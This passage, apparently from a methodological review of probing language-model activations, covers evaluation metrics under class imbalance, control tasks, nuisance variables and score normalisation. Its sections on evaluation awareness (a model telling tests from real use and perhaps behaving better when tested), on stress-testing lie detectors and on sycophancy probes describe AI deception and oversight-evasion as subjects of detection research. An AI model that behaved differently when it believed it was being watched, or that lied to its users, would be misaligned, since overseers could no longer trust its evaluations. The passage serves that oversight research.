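| 100 questions | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 other sentences | 990 | 8,910 |

This is a *confusion matrix*. The true positive rate is the share of questions that the activation correctly identifies, 90/100, and the true negative rate is the share of other sentences that it correctly identifies as non-questions, 8,910/9,900. The next table shows five scores as questions become rarer while both rates stay at 0.9. The last column is for a probe that ignores Z.

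| Score | 50% questions | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Ignoring Z, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Entropy minus cross-entropy, bits | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0 |

Accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, weighted by how common each kind of sentence is. As questions become rarer, it approaches the true negative rate and depends very little on whether the probe can recognise a question. It stays at 0.90 here only because the two rates are equal, and when questions make up 1% of the sentences, it is well below the majority-class baseline of 0.99.

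**Balanced accuracy** is the plain average of the two rates, so the share of questions does not affect it.

The **area under the ROC curve** (AUROC) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen question higher than a randomly chosen sentence that isn't a question, counting ties as half. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that this meaning is the same however unbalanced the classes are. In *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, Li (2024) compared 18 measures across 156 simulated scenarios and found that AUROC varied least as the class balance changed.

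AUROC has a further advantage over balanced accuracy when researchers train the probe on the unbalanced data. When only 1% of sentences are questions, even a sentence with an activation of 1 is probably not a question, so a probe that picks the more probable label will never label a sentence a question. Its balanced accuracy will be 0.50, the same as that of a probe that doesn't use Z. Its AUROC will still be 0.90, because it gives sentences with an activation of 1 an 8% probability of being questions and the others 0.1%. Giving the two classes equal weight in training would restore the balanced accuracy.

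**Matthews correlation** is the correlation between predicted and true labels. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. In terms of the true positive rate (TPR), the true negative rate (TNR), the share of questions φ and the share of sentences labelled as questions β, it is

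MCC = (TPR + TNR − 1) × √(φ(1 − φ) / (β(1 − β)))

In the confusion matrix above, φ is 0.01 and β is 0.108, which gives a Matthews correlation of 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.26. It is low because there are 990 false alarms for 90 correct detections. Those false alarms matter to someone who wants to use the activation to pick out questions in real conversations, but they matter much less for whether Z encodes the attribute, since the researcher usually decides how many questions to include. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) favours Matthews correlation but concedes that if the balance of a test set is arbitrary, it may be best to ignore measures that depend on it.

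**Entropy minus cross-entropy** is the lower bound on mutual information from the first section. A probe that ignores Z and always outputs the label frequencies scores zero, so the majority class cannot inflate the bound. But the bound is small for any rare attribute, and dividing it by the entropy only partly corrects for this, as the previous section showed. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) report this ratio alongside accuracy, and they call accuracy potentially misleading on unbalanced data.

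The bound also depends on the quality of the probe's probabilities. One of the probes trained by Zhang and colleagues had an accuracy of 66%, far above the 37% baseline, but its cross-entropy was 1.89 bits and the entropy of the answers was only 1.83, so the bound was zero. The probe was probably overconfident, because it had 2,048 inputs and only about 150 training questions, although Zhang and colleagues describe its predictions as accurate but uncertain. Two of their other probes had a cross-entropy of about 2.8 bits. Giving each of the four answers a probability of 25% would have resulted in only 2 bits, so those two probes must have been confidently wrong about some questions. The bound of zero is clearly too low. By Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given error rate, 66% accuracy on these questions implies at least 0.36 bits, leaving aside sampling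 error.

For a yes-or-no attribute, AUROC is usually the best measure of whether Z distinguishes the two values. The information bound is a useful second measure of how much information Z gives about the attribute in this dataset.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An attribute can vary widely across a dataset and still hardly vary for any one word. The word "the" is nearly always a determiner, and most English words have one usual part of speech. A probe could therefore do well by recognising each word and recalling its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how far such memorisation can go. For parts of speech, it works as follows:

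1. For each distinct word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's **selectivity**.

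The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. The highest possible control accuracy is roughly the share of test-set words that also occur in the training set.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model whose word vectors depend on the sentence. These are their results for its first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
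|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because the probe could have memorised the real tags, though this doesn't prove that it did. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

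Accuracy and selectivity also ranked the layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second) but less selective (26.0, against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because the probe can more easily identify the word from it.

A control task can also reveal that a probe's score comes from guessing the majority class, if the random labels have the same frequencies as the real ones. Always guessing the most common label then gives about the same accuracy on both tasks, so the selectivity is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues drew their control labels uniformly from the four answers. A probe that always answered A would score 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the control, a selectivity of 12 points even though it ignores its input. Their main results exceeded 25 points, so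 this does not overturn them.

### Shuffled labels and permuted targets

A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among the examples. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predicted whether a language model's answers to medical questions were correct. Their AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with the real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones. This shows that the probes found a real association in the data, but not which feature they relied on. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature, including any that accidentally goes along with correctness, so the result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the probes read correctness and no spurious structure.

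Shuffling labels across individual examples is also a weak test of memorisation, because learning one example's random label doesn't help a probe predict another's. Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to beat because words recur, so a probe can reuse the random label it learned for a word. Other researchers have adapted the idea to whatever recurs in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from successive positions in a language model's reasoning, where the success rate depends on the position. One control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so a probe trained on them can learn each position's success rate but nothing more. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026)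 uses both shuffled labels and a probe given only short runs of characters from the text, which tests whether the activations were necessary.

For numerical attributes, researchers can permute the target values. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, predicted the coordinates of 3,527 cities from several language models, then randomly reassigned the coordinates among the cities and retrained the probe. They repeated this ten times, averaged the errors and calculated

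probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real targets) / (error on the permuted targets)

A linear probe's error reduction was 0.555 for the larger version of BERT and 0.364 for GPT-2. Because this ratio compares the probe's error with a baseline error, it protects against mistaking a tiny error for success when the target is nearly constant and the baseline error is tiny too.

A control probe, trained on permuted targets, has nothing to learn, so it can do no better than predict the mean. With squared error, the error reduction is therefore close to R². But if the control probe overfits, its error is larger than that of the mean, which makes the real probe look better. This seems to have happened when Liétard and colleagues predicted countries' populations. GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of any model with a linear probe (0.372), even though its error on the real populations was the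 largest. Researchers who permute targets should therefore also report R².

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed Pythia, a family of open language models, for numerical statistics such as how common each word or sequence of words is. As a control, they gave each distinct sequence a random value, then calculated selectivity by subtracting the control R² from the ordinary R². No sequence appears in both their training and test sets, so memorising the random values cannot raise the control score, and selectivity should be close to the ordinary R². In their part-of-speech task, many words appear in both sets, so selectivity there does allow for memorisation.

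### What control accuracy depends on

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe could learn a control task. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring control accuracy on GPT-2 before and after replacing its trained weights with random ones. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, it would have stayed the same. It fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. It fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for Li and colleagues' own method, which trains vectors to insert before GPT-2's input so that the model itself outputs the answer.

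Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the representation. Ranking probing methods by selectivity can also be misleading. On the random network, the insertion method was the worst of the three at the real part-of-speech task. Its accuracy was 13.1%, barely above the majority-class baseline of 12.6%, while the linear probe reached 38.8%. Yet the insertion method had the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, which would suggest that it does the most learning of its own.

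The objection is less of a problem for Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which already relied on words being easier to identify in some layers than in others. But it means that a difference in selectivity between two networks could come from either the real task or the control task. Reporting the accuracy on both tasks lets readers see which one it came from.

### A property that never varied in training

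All the examples so far concern variation in the probing dataset, but variation in the network's own training data might matter in the same way. A network trained only on past-tense sentences, for example, might not encode tense because it would not need to tell tenses apart. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They started with MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs for training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and selected 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained several networks on these pairs and others on random samples of MultiNLI of the same size.

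They then probed all the networks with a separate dataset in which past and present were equally common. No verb appeared in both the probe's training and test sets, so the probe could not succeed by memorising verbs. For one type of network, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy when the network had been trained only on the past tense, and 82.9% when it had been trained on the random sample. The results were similar when the subject or object was always singular.

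Much of this came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text that presumably contained every tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for the same type of network fell to 63.1% after past-only training and 63.8% after the mixed training. Both are still above the 50% baseline, and they still differ by less than one percentage point.

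The control was imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues assigned tense automatically, using a method that agreed with existing labels 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. They also fixed the tense of only the main verb, so other verbs in a sentence could differ. Still, removing most of the variation in tense made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy.

A network can also encode a property that varies in its training data but is useless for its task. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in networks with smaller hidden layers.

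A researcher therefore cannot conclude that a network fails to encode a property just because the property didn't vary in the training data. The probing dataset needs to vary in that property whether or not the training data does. If Ravichander and colleagues had also probed with their past-tense training sentences, a probe that always answered "past" would have scored 100% on every network.

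## What if the attribute varies only together with something else?

An attribute can vary widely in a probing dataset and still be impossible to study there because something else varies with it. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 statements, half of them true, to test whether a language model encodes whether a statement is true. The true statements are mostly short and the false ones mostly long, so a probe that picks up only length will look like a good detector of truth. Length is a **nuisance variable**, C, meaning a property other than A that may vary with A.

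What counts is **conditional variation**, the variation left in A among inputs that share the same value of C. For a categorical attribute, this is the conditional entropy

H(A|C) = Σ p(c) H(A | C = c)

which is the entropy of A within each group, averaged so that larger groups count for more. For a numerical attribute it is Var(A|C), by which we mean the variance within each group, averaged in the same way. The information that Z gives about A beyond what C already gives is

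I(A;Z|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|Z,C)

For a categorical attribute A, I(A;Z|C) cannot exceed H(A|C). If C determines A throughout the dataset, I(A;Z|C) is zero for every network, however large H(A) is.

### A dataset with 95% agreement

Suppose truth and shortness agree in 950 of the 1,000 statements:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| True | 475 | 25 |
| False | 25 | 475 |

Half the statements are true, so H(A) is 1 bit. But 95% of the short statements are true and 95% of the long ones are false, so H(A|C) is only 0.29 bits. Holding length fixed reduces the variance of A from 0.25 to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which is 19% of the original. Only 50 statements, the long true ones and the short false ones, can distinguish a probe that reads truth from one that reads length. If the researcher sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, about 10 of those 50 will be in the test set.

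Here are the scores for three imaginary networks:

| What Z encodes | Accuracy, all 1,000 | I(A;Z), bits | Accuracy, the 50 exceptions | I(A;Z\|C), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 95% | 0.71 | 0% | 0 |
| Truth, wrong for a random 5% | 95% | 0.71 | 95% | 0.17 |
| Truth, without error | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.29 |

The first two networks have the same accuracy and the same number of bits, although the first does not encode truth at all.

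However, a probe can fail on the exceptions even if Z encodes truth. Suppose Z encodes length without error and truth with an error in 10% of statements. When the truth signal for a short statement is "false", the odds from length are 19 to 1 that the statement is true, and the odds from the signal are only 9 to 1 that it is false, so "true" is still the better guess. An ideal probe trained on this dataset would therefore predict from length alone and get all 50 exceptions wrong. I(A;Z|C) would be 0.12 bits, so Z contains information about truth beyond what length provides, but using it would not improve the probe's accuracy on this dataset.

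A researcher can get a lower bound on I(A;Z|C) much as in the first section, by subtracting from H(A|C) the cross-entropy of a probe that receives both Z and C. But I(A;Z|C) can be positive even when Z alone is useless. If Z recorded only whether truth and shortness matched, anyone who also knew the length could work out the truth, so I(A;Z|C) would be the full 0.29 bits, but I(A;Z) would be zero. It is therefore worth checking that a single probe, given only Z, does well on the short and long statements separately.

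For a numerical attribute, the total variance is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means. Suppose a set of recordings has equal numbers of men and women. The men's voices average 120 Hz and the women's 210 Hz, with a standard deviation of 20 Hz within each sex. The variance within groups is 400 and the variance between them is 45² = 2,025, so the overall standard deviation is 49 Hz. If a network encoded only the speaker's sex, a probe would reach an R² for pitch of 2,025/2,425 = 0.84. If the network encoded pitch itself, with the 10 Hz noise of the earlier example, the probe would reach 0.96 overall but 0.80 within each sex. Range restriction again causes the drop to 0.80, so some drop in score after fixing C is expected even when the encoding is good.

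### Equally accurate probes that rely on different things

A probe with a perfect AUROC can still rely heavily on C. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives the example of a probe that scores true statements 1 and false ones 0, then adds 0.5 if the statement is short. True statements then score 1 or 1.5 and false ones 0 or 0.5, so every true statement ranks above every false one and the AUROC is 1. But shortening a statement raises its score half as much as making it true would.

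Klein measured how often this happens, using the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one of four experiments, probes had to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, and the nuisance was the subject's gender. Klein built training sets in which occupation and gender agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of biographies, then edited test biographies so that only the gender changed. At 90% agreement, 65 probes on Qwen2.5-7B were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Switching the gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores. At 70% agreement, the shift for the most accurate probes was between 1% and 14%, and at 50% there was little net shift.

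The probe's training data seems to matter more than any natural link between the two properties. In Amazon reviews, 68% of pleased reviewers and 66% of the others refer to themselves. Yet when Klein sampled training reviews so that self-reference and negative sentiment agreed 90% of the time, adding or removing an "I" or "my" shifted the sentiment scores of the equally accurate probes on Qwen2.5-7B by 11% to 22% of the gap. The probes learned this association from the probing dataset, since the model had no obvious reason to make it.

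### Evaluation awareness and multiple-choice format

In published datasets, A and C can agree completely. Developers test language models before release, and a model that could tell a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test. Several groups have looked for this ability, called *evaluation awareness*, by training probes to separate test prompts from everyday ones. The test prompts usually come from benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice, and the everyday ones come from conversations with chatbots. Format then predicts the label perfectly, so H(A|C) is zero.

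Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026) separated context (test or everyday) from format (structured or casual) by using all four combinations. The structured tests came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The casual everyday prompts were the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot logs. For the structured everyday prompts, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The casual tests were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning.

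Devbunova trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe saw only structured tests and casual everyday prompts, 1,076 of each, sampled to have similar lengths. The paired probe saw all four kinds. This is the share of each kind that the probes at layer 24 classified as a test:

| Prompts | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
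|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Everyday use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday use | Structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts almost entirely by format, and probes at other layers gave nearly the same figures. Rewriting everyday prompts in an academic style without changing their structure left close to 0% classified as tests, so tone was not responsible. An early version of the rewritten prompts also contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in by mistake. Removing those answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites classified as tests from between 55% and 70% to about 95%, so this second accidental difference had been hiding part of the effect of format.

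The paired probe's results may be weaker evidence of evaluation awareness than they appear. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (June 2026) described the paired design as recovering a genuine context signal. The probe did detect something other than format, since it gave opposite answers for structured tests and structured everyday prompts. But all the everyday prompts came from ShareGPT and none of the tests did, so a prompt's source still predicts its context perfectly. The first line of a MuTual dialogue is also an odd example of a test, which Devbunova calls an approximation, because little in it suggests that anyone is being tested. A probe that classifies 100% of such lines as tests may well have learned to recognise MuTual.

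Nayan and colleagues also reused the four sets of prompts to ask language models directly whether each prompt was a test. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508 on these prompts, down from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, down from 0.644. Both models correctly labelled structured tests over 90% of the time but almost never labelled structured everyday prompts as everyday.

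They then applied probes trained on other data to the same prompts in ten Gemma models. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer, but the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers on the test data raises the score even if there is no signal. The evidence that these models represent context separately from format is therefore weaker than the paired probe's 100% suggests, though these results do not show that the models fail to do so.

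### Lie detectors and obedience

Probes that detect lies have the same problem, with nuisance variables that are harder to notice. Language models learn to be honest, so a true answer is usually also the more likely answer and the one that obeys instructions. In September 2026 von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets in which truth runs against one of these companions:

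- *Likelihood* (200 answers). The model reads a quiz in which earlier wrong answers earned points and right ones did not. This makes a wrong answer to the next question more likely than a right one.
- *Persona belief* (200 answers). The model plays a character called Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions allow the reply to agree or disagree with Nora.
- *Instruction compliance* (400 answers). The instructions demand square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets and an incorrect one in square brackets.

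Von Klinski and colleagues also collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave half of them under an ordinary assistant prompt and half while playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The label could be predicted from the prompt alone, so they then placed both answers to each question after the same prompt. After the assistant prompt, the truthful answer is more likely than the lie and follows the prompt better, while the reverse is true after the character's prompt.

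They tested nine probes based on earlier work and one new one. These are the AUROCs of five of them on Llama 3.3 70B, for ranking true answers above lies:

| Training data of the probe | Assistant prompt | Character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply when asked "Did you lie?" | 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
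| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third probe's AUROC of 0.03 in the compliance test means that it separates the two kinds of answer almost perfectly but ranks the obedient falsehoods as the true ones. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes also scored below 0.5 in this test. The ninth scored 0.96, but it reversed the ranking on several other tests. Seven of the nine scored below 0.5 on Gemma 3 27B, and four did on Gemma 4 31B.

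The probe in the first row has an even more basic limitation, because the truth of its training statements never varies. They are all true scientific statements, each placed once after an order to be honest and once after an order to be dishonest. Its developers chose this design because they wanted to detect dishonesty rather than falsehood, but it gave the probe no examples from which to learn how true statements differ from false ones.

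Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on true and false statements plus *forced-opposite questions*. In one such question, the model is told to always answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, so the disobedient answer "Yes" is labeled true. These questions make up a third of the training data. If we count a falsehood as disobeying the request to state a fact, they reduce the agreement between truth and obedience from 100% to about 67% and raise H(A|C) from 0 to 0.92 bits. The fourth row of the table shows nearly the same probe trained without them. Adding them, with the topics unchanged, raised the score under the character prompt from 0.89 to 0.98 and the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00. The earlier probes therefore failed even though the activations contained the information they needed.

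The perfect scores in the three special tests are weak evidence on their own. In the compliance test, truth and obedience always conflict, so a probe that detected disobedience would also score 1.00. Klein makes the same point about testing only on conflicting cases. The comparison between the first two columns is more convincing, because the new probe does equally well when truth and obedience align and when they conflict. There may be other, unidentified nuisance variables. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 in all three special tests but only 0.17 under the character prompts.

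### Removing the examples that a probe could memorise

An older study dealt with a nuisance variable by removing examples instead of adding them. It concerned *edge probing*, a family of tests popular around 2019. In these tests, a probe receives only the vectors for one or two phrases in a sentence and labels them, for instance with a part of speech or a grammatical relation. Probes often did surprisingly well on vectors from random networks, and many researchers concluded that the probe was learning the task by itself.

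Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge probing datasets. They counted the test items whose phrase also appeared in the training set, always with the same label, because a probe could get these right by memorising. The share was 98% for parts of speech in the large OntoNotes collection and 87% for names of people, places and organisations in another collection, but 3% to 7% in three datasets about the relations between phrases. The phrase itself is the nuisance variable here, as it is in the memorisation that Hewitt and Liang's control task measures.

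They then tested probes trained on BERT and on a copy of BERT with random weights, after removing the memorisable items from the test set. For parts of speech in OntoNotes, with a one-hidden-layer probe, their figures imply that accuracy on the full test set was about 97% for the trained network and 80% for the random one. On the remaining items it was 83% and 28%, so the gap grew from about 17 points to 55. The random network lost more accuracy than the trained one in 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that the random networks' good results came largely from the datasets, and that more elaborate probes may be unnecessary when the dataset is large.

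There were exceptions. In one dataset about whether two words have a direct grammatical link, a linear probe still scored 64.5% on trained BERT and 63.1% on random BERT after filtering, though a probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% and 80.1%. On a small set of difficult pronouns, the linear probe stayed near 50% for both networks. In the OntoNotes data on whether two phrases refer to the same thing, filtering raised the accuracy because of the same surplus of "no" answers that affected Li and colleagues' probes. Ray Choudhury and Kalra had to balance the answers in that dataset to make the comparison meaningful.

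The filtering affected more than memorisation, because many of the remaining items were phrases that the probe had never seen in training. A trained network can often classify an unfamiliar word by its resemblance to familiar ones, without using the surrounding sentence, while a random network mostly cannot. So the wider gap shows that BERT encodes more than the identity of each word, but not that the extra information comes from context. Testing only on words that occur with several labels, such as "run" as a noun and as a verb, would show whether it does, because the label would vary while the word stayed the same.

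### Finding nuisance variables that nobody has named

In all these studies, the researchers already suspected a particular nuisance variable. A more general check is to train a simple classifier on surface features of the inputs, such as length, punctuation or word counts, without using the network. If the classifier predicts the labels well, the dataset contains a shortcut, and the features with the largest weights suggest what that shortcut is.

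Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran this check on 400 prompts that several groups had used to measure evaluation awareness. A classifier given only which of 725 words each prompt contained reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with an average of 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. The words that most strongly predicted a test included "choice" and "choices", and those that most strongly predicted everyday use included "write" and "message". Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595, so a researcher who checked only length would have missed nearly all of the problem.

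Noël then tested how well a method with no information about evaluation could score by using such a shortcut. The original method subtracts the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set and uses the difference as a direction for scoring new prompts. Noël kept this procedure but randomly chose, for each pair of prompts, which one's activations to subtract from the other's. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the best layer was chosen.

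This also affects one of Nayan and colleagues' main results, from which they concluded that the internal representation survives changes of format. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with prompts from the same dataset, and its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above on three rewritten versions, even though the model's own answers fell below chance on two of them. But the rewritten versions added the same instructions before or after every prompt, so the words that reveal the label were probably still there.

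How worrying a high surface score is depends on the attribute. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studies contamination, meaning whether a benchmark question was in a model's training data. Nothing in the text of a question determines this, so Braun requires that someone who sees only the text should do no better than chance at guessing which set a question came from. Many published datasets fail because their authors took the contaminated texts from before a certain date and the clean ones from after it, and the two differ in topic and style. Truth and sentiment are different, because they depend on the text, and a good enough text classifier is bound to succeed. For such attributes, the classifier should get only crude features, and the researcher has to judge whether the most useful ones belong to the attribute. (Its score can also serve as a floor, as the next section explains.)

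Another check is to test the probe separately on each source, topic or template. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes on five datasets for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, and tested each probe on all five. The datasets fell into two clusters. Probes worked well on other datasets in their own cluster and poorly on datasets in the other cluster. Either each cluster has its own nuisance variable or "sycophancy" names two different attributes, and the scores alone don't show which.

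Averages can hide differences of this kind. Von Klinski and colleagues' new lie detector averaged an AUROC of 0.90 under the character prompts on Gemma 3, but only 0.69 when the character was a wizard from Harry Potter. They suggest that models have learned so much about such fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one.

### When holding C fixed removes part of A

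Controlling for C can also remove part of the attribute itself. Suppose that how negative a review is equals the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one that the writer expresses through negation ("doesn't work") and one through negative words ("awful"). A network that encodes only the first part encodes half of the attribute, so a probe would get an R² of 0.5. If a researcher holds negation fixed, the score falls to zero. This does not show that the network fails to encode negativity, because the control removed the part that the network encodes.

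Klein's edits give some idea of how common this is. In the biographies, a language model could usually switch the gender without changing anything else. Two models, including the one that made the edits, judged each edit, and 93% passed both. For negation in the Amazon reviews, 58% passed. Two other models read a sample of those that passed and flagged 12% to 22% of them for changing the opinion or a fact, or for garbling the text. For example, changing "not good" to "bad" removes a negation but also makes the review harsher. Klein also tried to vary the group mentioned in toxic comments by replacing words for Muslims or gay people with words for Christians or straight people. Only 13% of these edits passed, mostly because the new comment made a different claim. For example, a comment about a baker discriminating against a gay couple changes meaning when the couple is straight.

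The same objection applies to evaluation awareness. Multiple-choice questions are common in tests and rare in conversation, so their format is evidence that someone is testing the model. An everyday message rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test to a human reader too. Classifying it as a test counts as a mistake only because Devbunova's labels record where the prompt came from, which neither the reader nor the model can see. If the claim is that a model registers signs of being tested, format is one of those signs, and holding it fixed removes part of the attribute. But format is a nuisance variable for the claim that a probe could warn developers when a model recognises a test in any form, and the standard probe does not support that claim.

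What to hold fixed therefore depends on the claim. A useful test is whether people who understand the attribute think C could change in an example without changing A. Source, file length, speaker, prompt template and answer position nearly always pass this test. They usually vary with A only because of how the dataset was assembled, so they are the safest things to control. Where C is partly bound up with A, as negation is with sentiment, it is better to report the score both with and without the control. The two scores together support a precise claim, such as that the network encodes negative sentiment beyond what negation words would reveal.

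Consequences of A need particular care. For example, contamination makes a model more likely to answer correctly. Braun therefore reads the activations before the answer appears, since a probe on later activations might detect the model's success instead of contamination. Matching the two sets on whether the model answers correctly would remove part of the effect under study. Among questions the model gets right, the contaminated ones would also tend to be harder, because memorisation helped with them, and a probe could then separate the sets by difficulty. Matching on how hard people find the questions avoids this, because that difficulty doesn't depend on the model's training data.

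## What range of scores could this dataset have produced?

A classifier that uses only surface features can reveal a shortcut in a dataset, and its score provides a baseline for the probe's score. In the example of true and short statements, length alone predicts truth with an R² of 0.81. A probe score of 0.85 on that dataset is much weaker evidence that the network encodes truth than the same score on a dataset where length doesn't predict truth. Garg generalizes this by comparing each probe score with the best score from simple features of the input and the best score from the whole input.

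Let B be the simple features and X the full input, which includes B. In the notation of the previous section,

floor = 1 − Var(A|B) / Var(A)

ceiling = 1 − Var(A|X) / Var(A)

The **floor** is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from B alone, and the **ceiling** is the highest it could reach from X. The gap between them is the **headroom**. A network computes Z from X, so no probe on Z can beat the ceiling, apart from sampling error. A probe can score below the floor, because the network may have discarded some of B. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

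share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the earlier recordings of men and women, sex explains 84% of the variance in pitch, so if B is sex and the ceiling is 1, the headroom is 0.16. The network that encodes only sex recovers none of this headroom, while the network that encodes pitch with 10 Hz of noise has an R² of 0.96, so it recovers about three-quarters of it.

### Two ways for the headroom to disappear

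The method is most useful when A depends partly on a hidden variable, U, that the network has to infer. Suppose A is the amount a diner pays, B is the bill before the tip, and U is the diner's generosity, which a language model has to infer from a transcript of the conversation at the table. If tips are tiny, the bill predicts the payment almost perfectly, so the floor rises nearly to the ceiling. The ceiling drops to the floor if the conversation contains no clues about generosity, because the full transcript then predicts the payment no better than the bill does. In either case, a probe score provides almost no evidence about whether the model has inferred generosity.

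Garg proves a bound for each case. If a change of one unit in U changes A by at most L, then

headroom ≤ L² Var(U|B) / Var(A)

If changing U can move A by at most M in total, then, with information in bits,

headroom ≤ 0.35 M² I(U;X|B) / Var(A)

For example, if payments have a standard deviation of $30, tips range from $0 to $10, and the conversation gives half a bit of information about generosity, the headroom is at most 0.35 × 100 × 0.5 / 900 = 0.02.

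The first bound covers the case where the attribute hardly varies. If all the diners are about equally generous, Var(U|B) is close to zero, and so is the headroom. The second bound covers the case where U varies widely but the input contains no information about it, which checking the labels cannot reveal.

### A lower score from an equally good encoding

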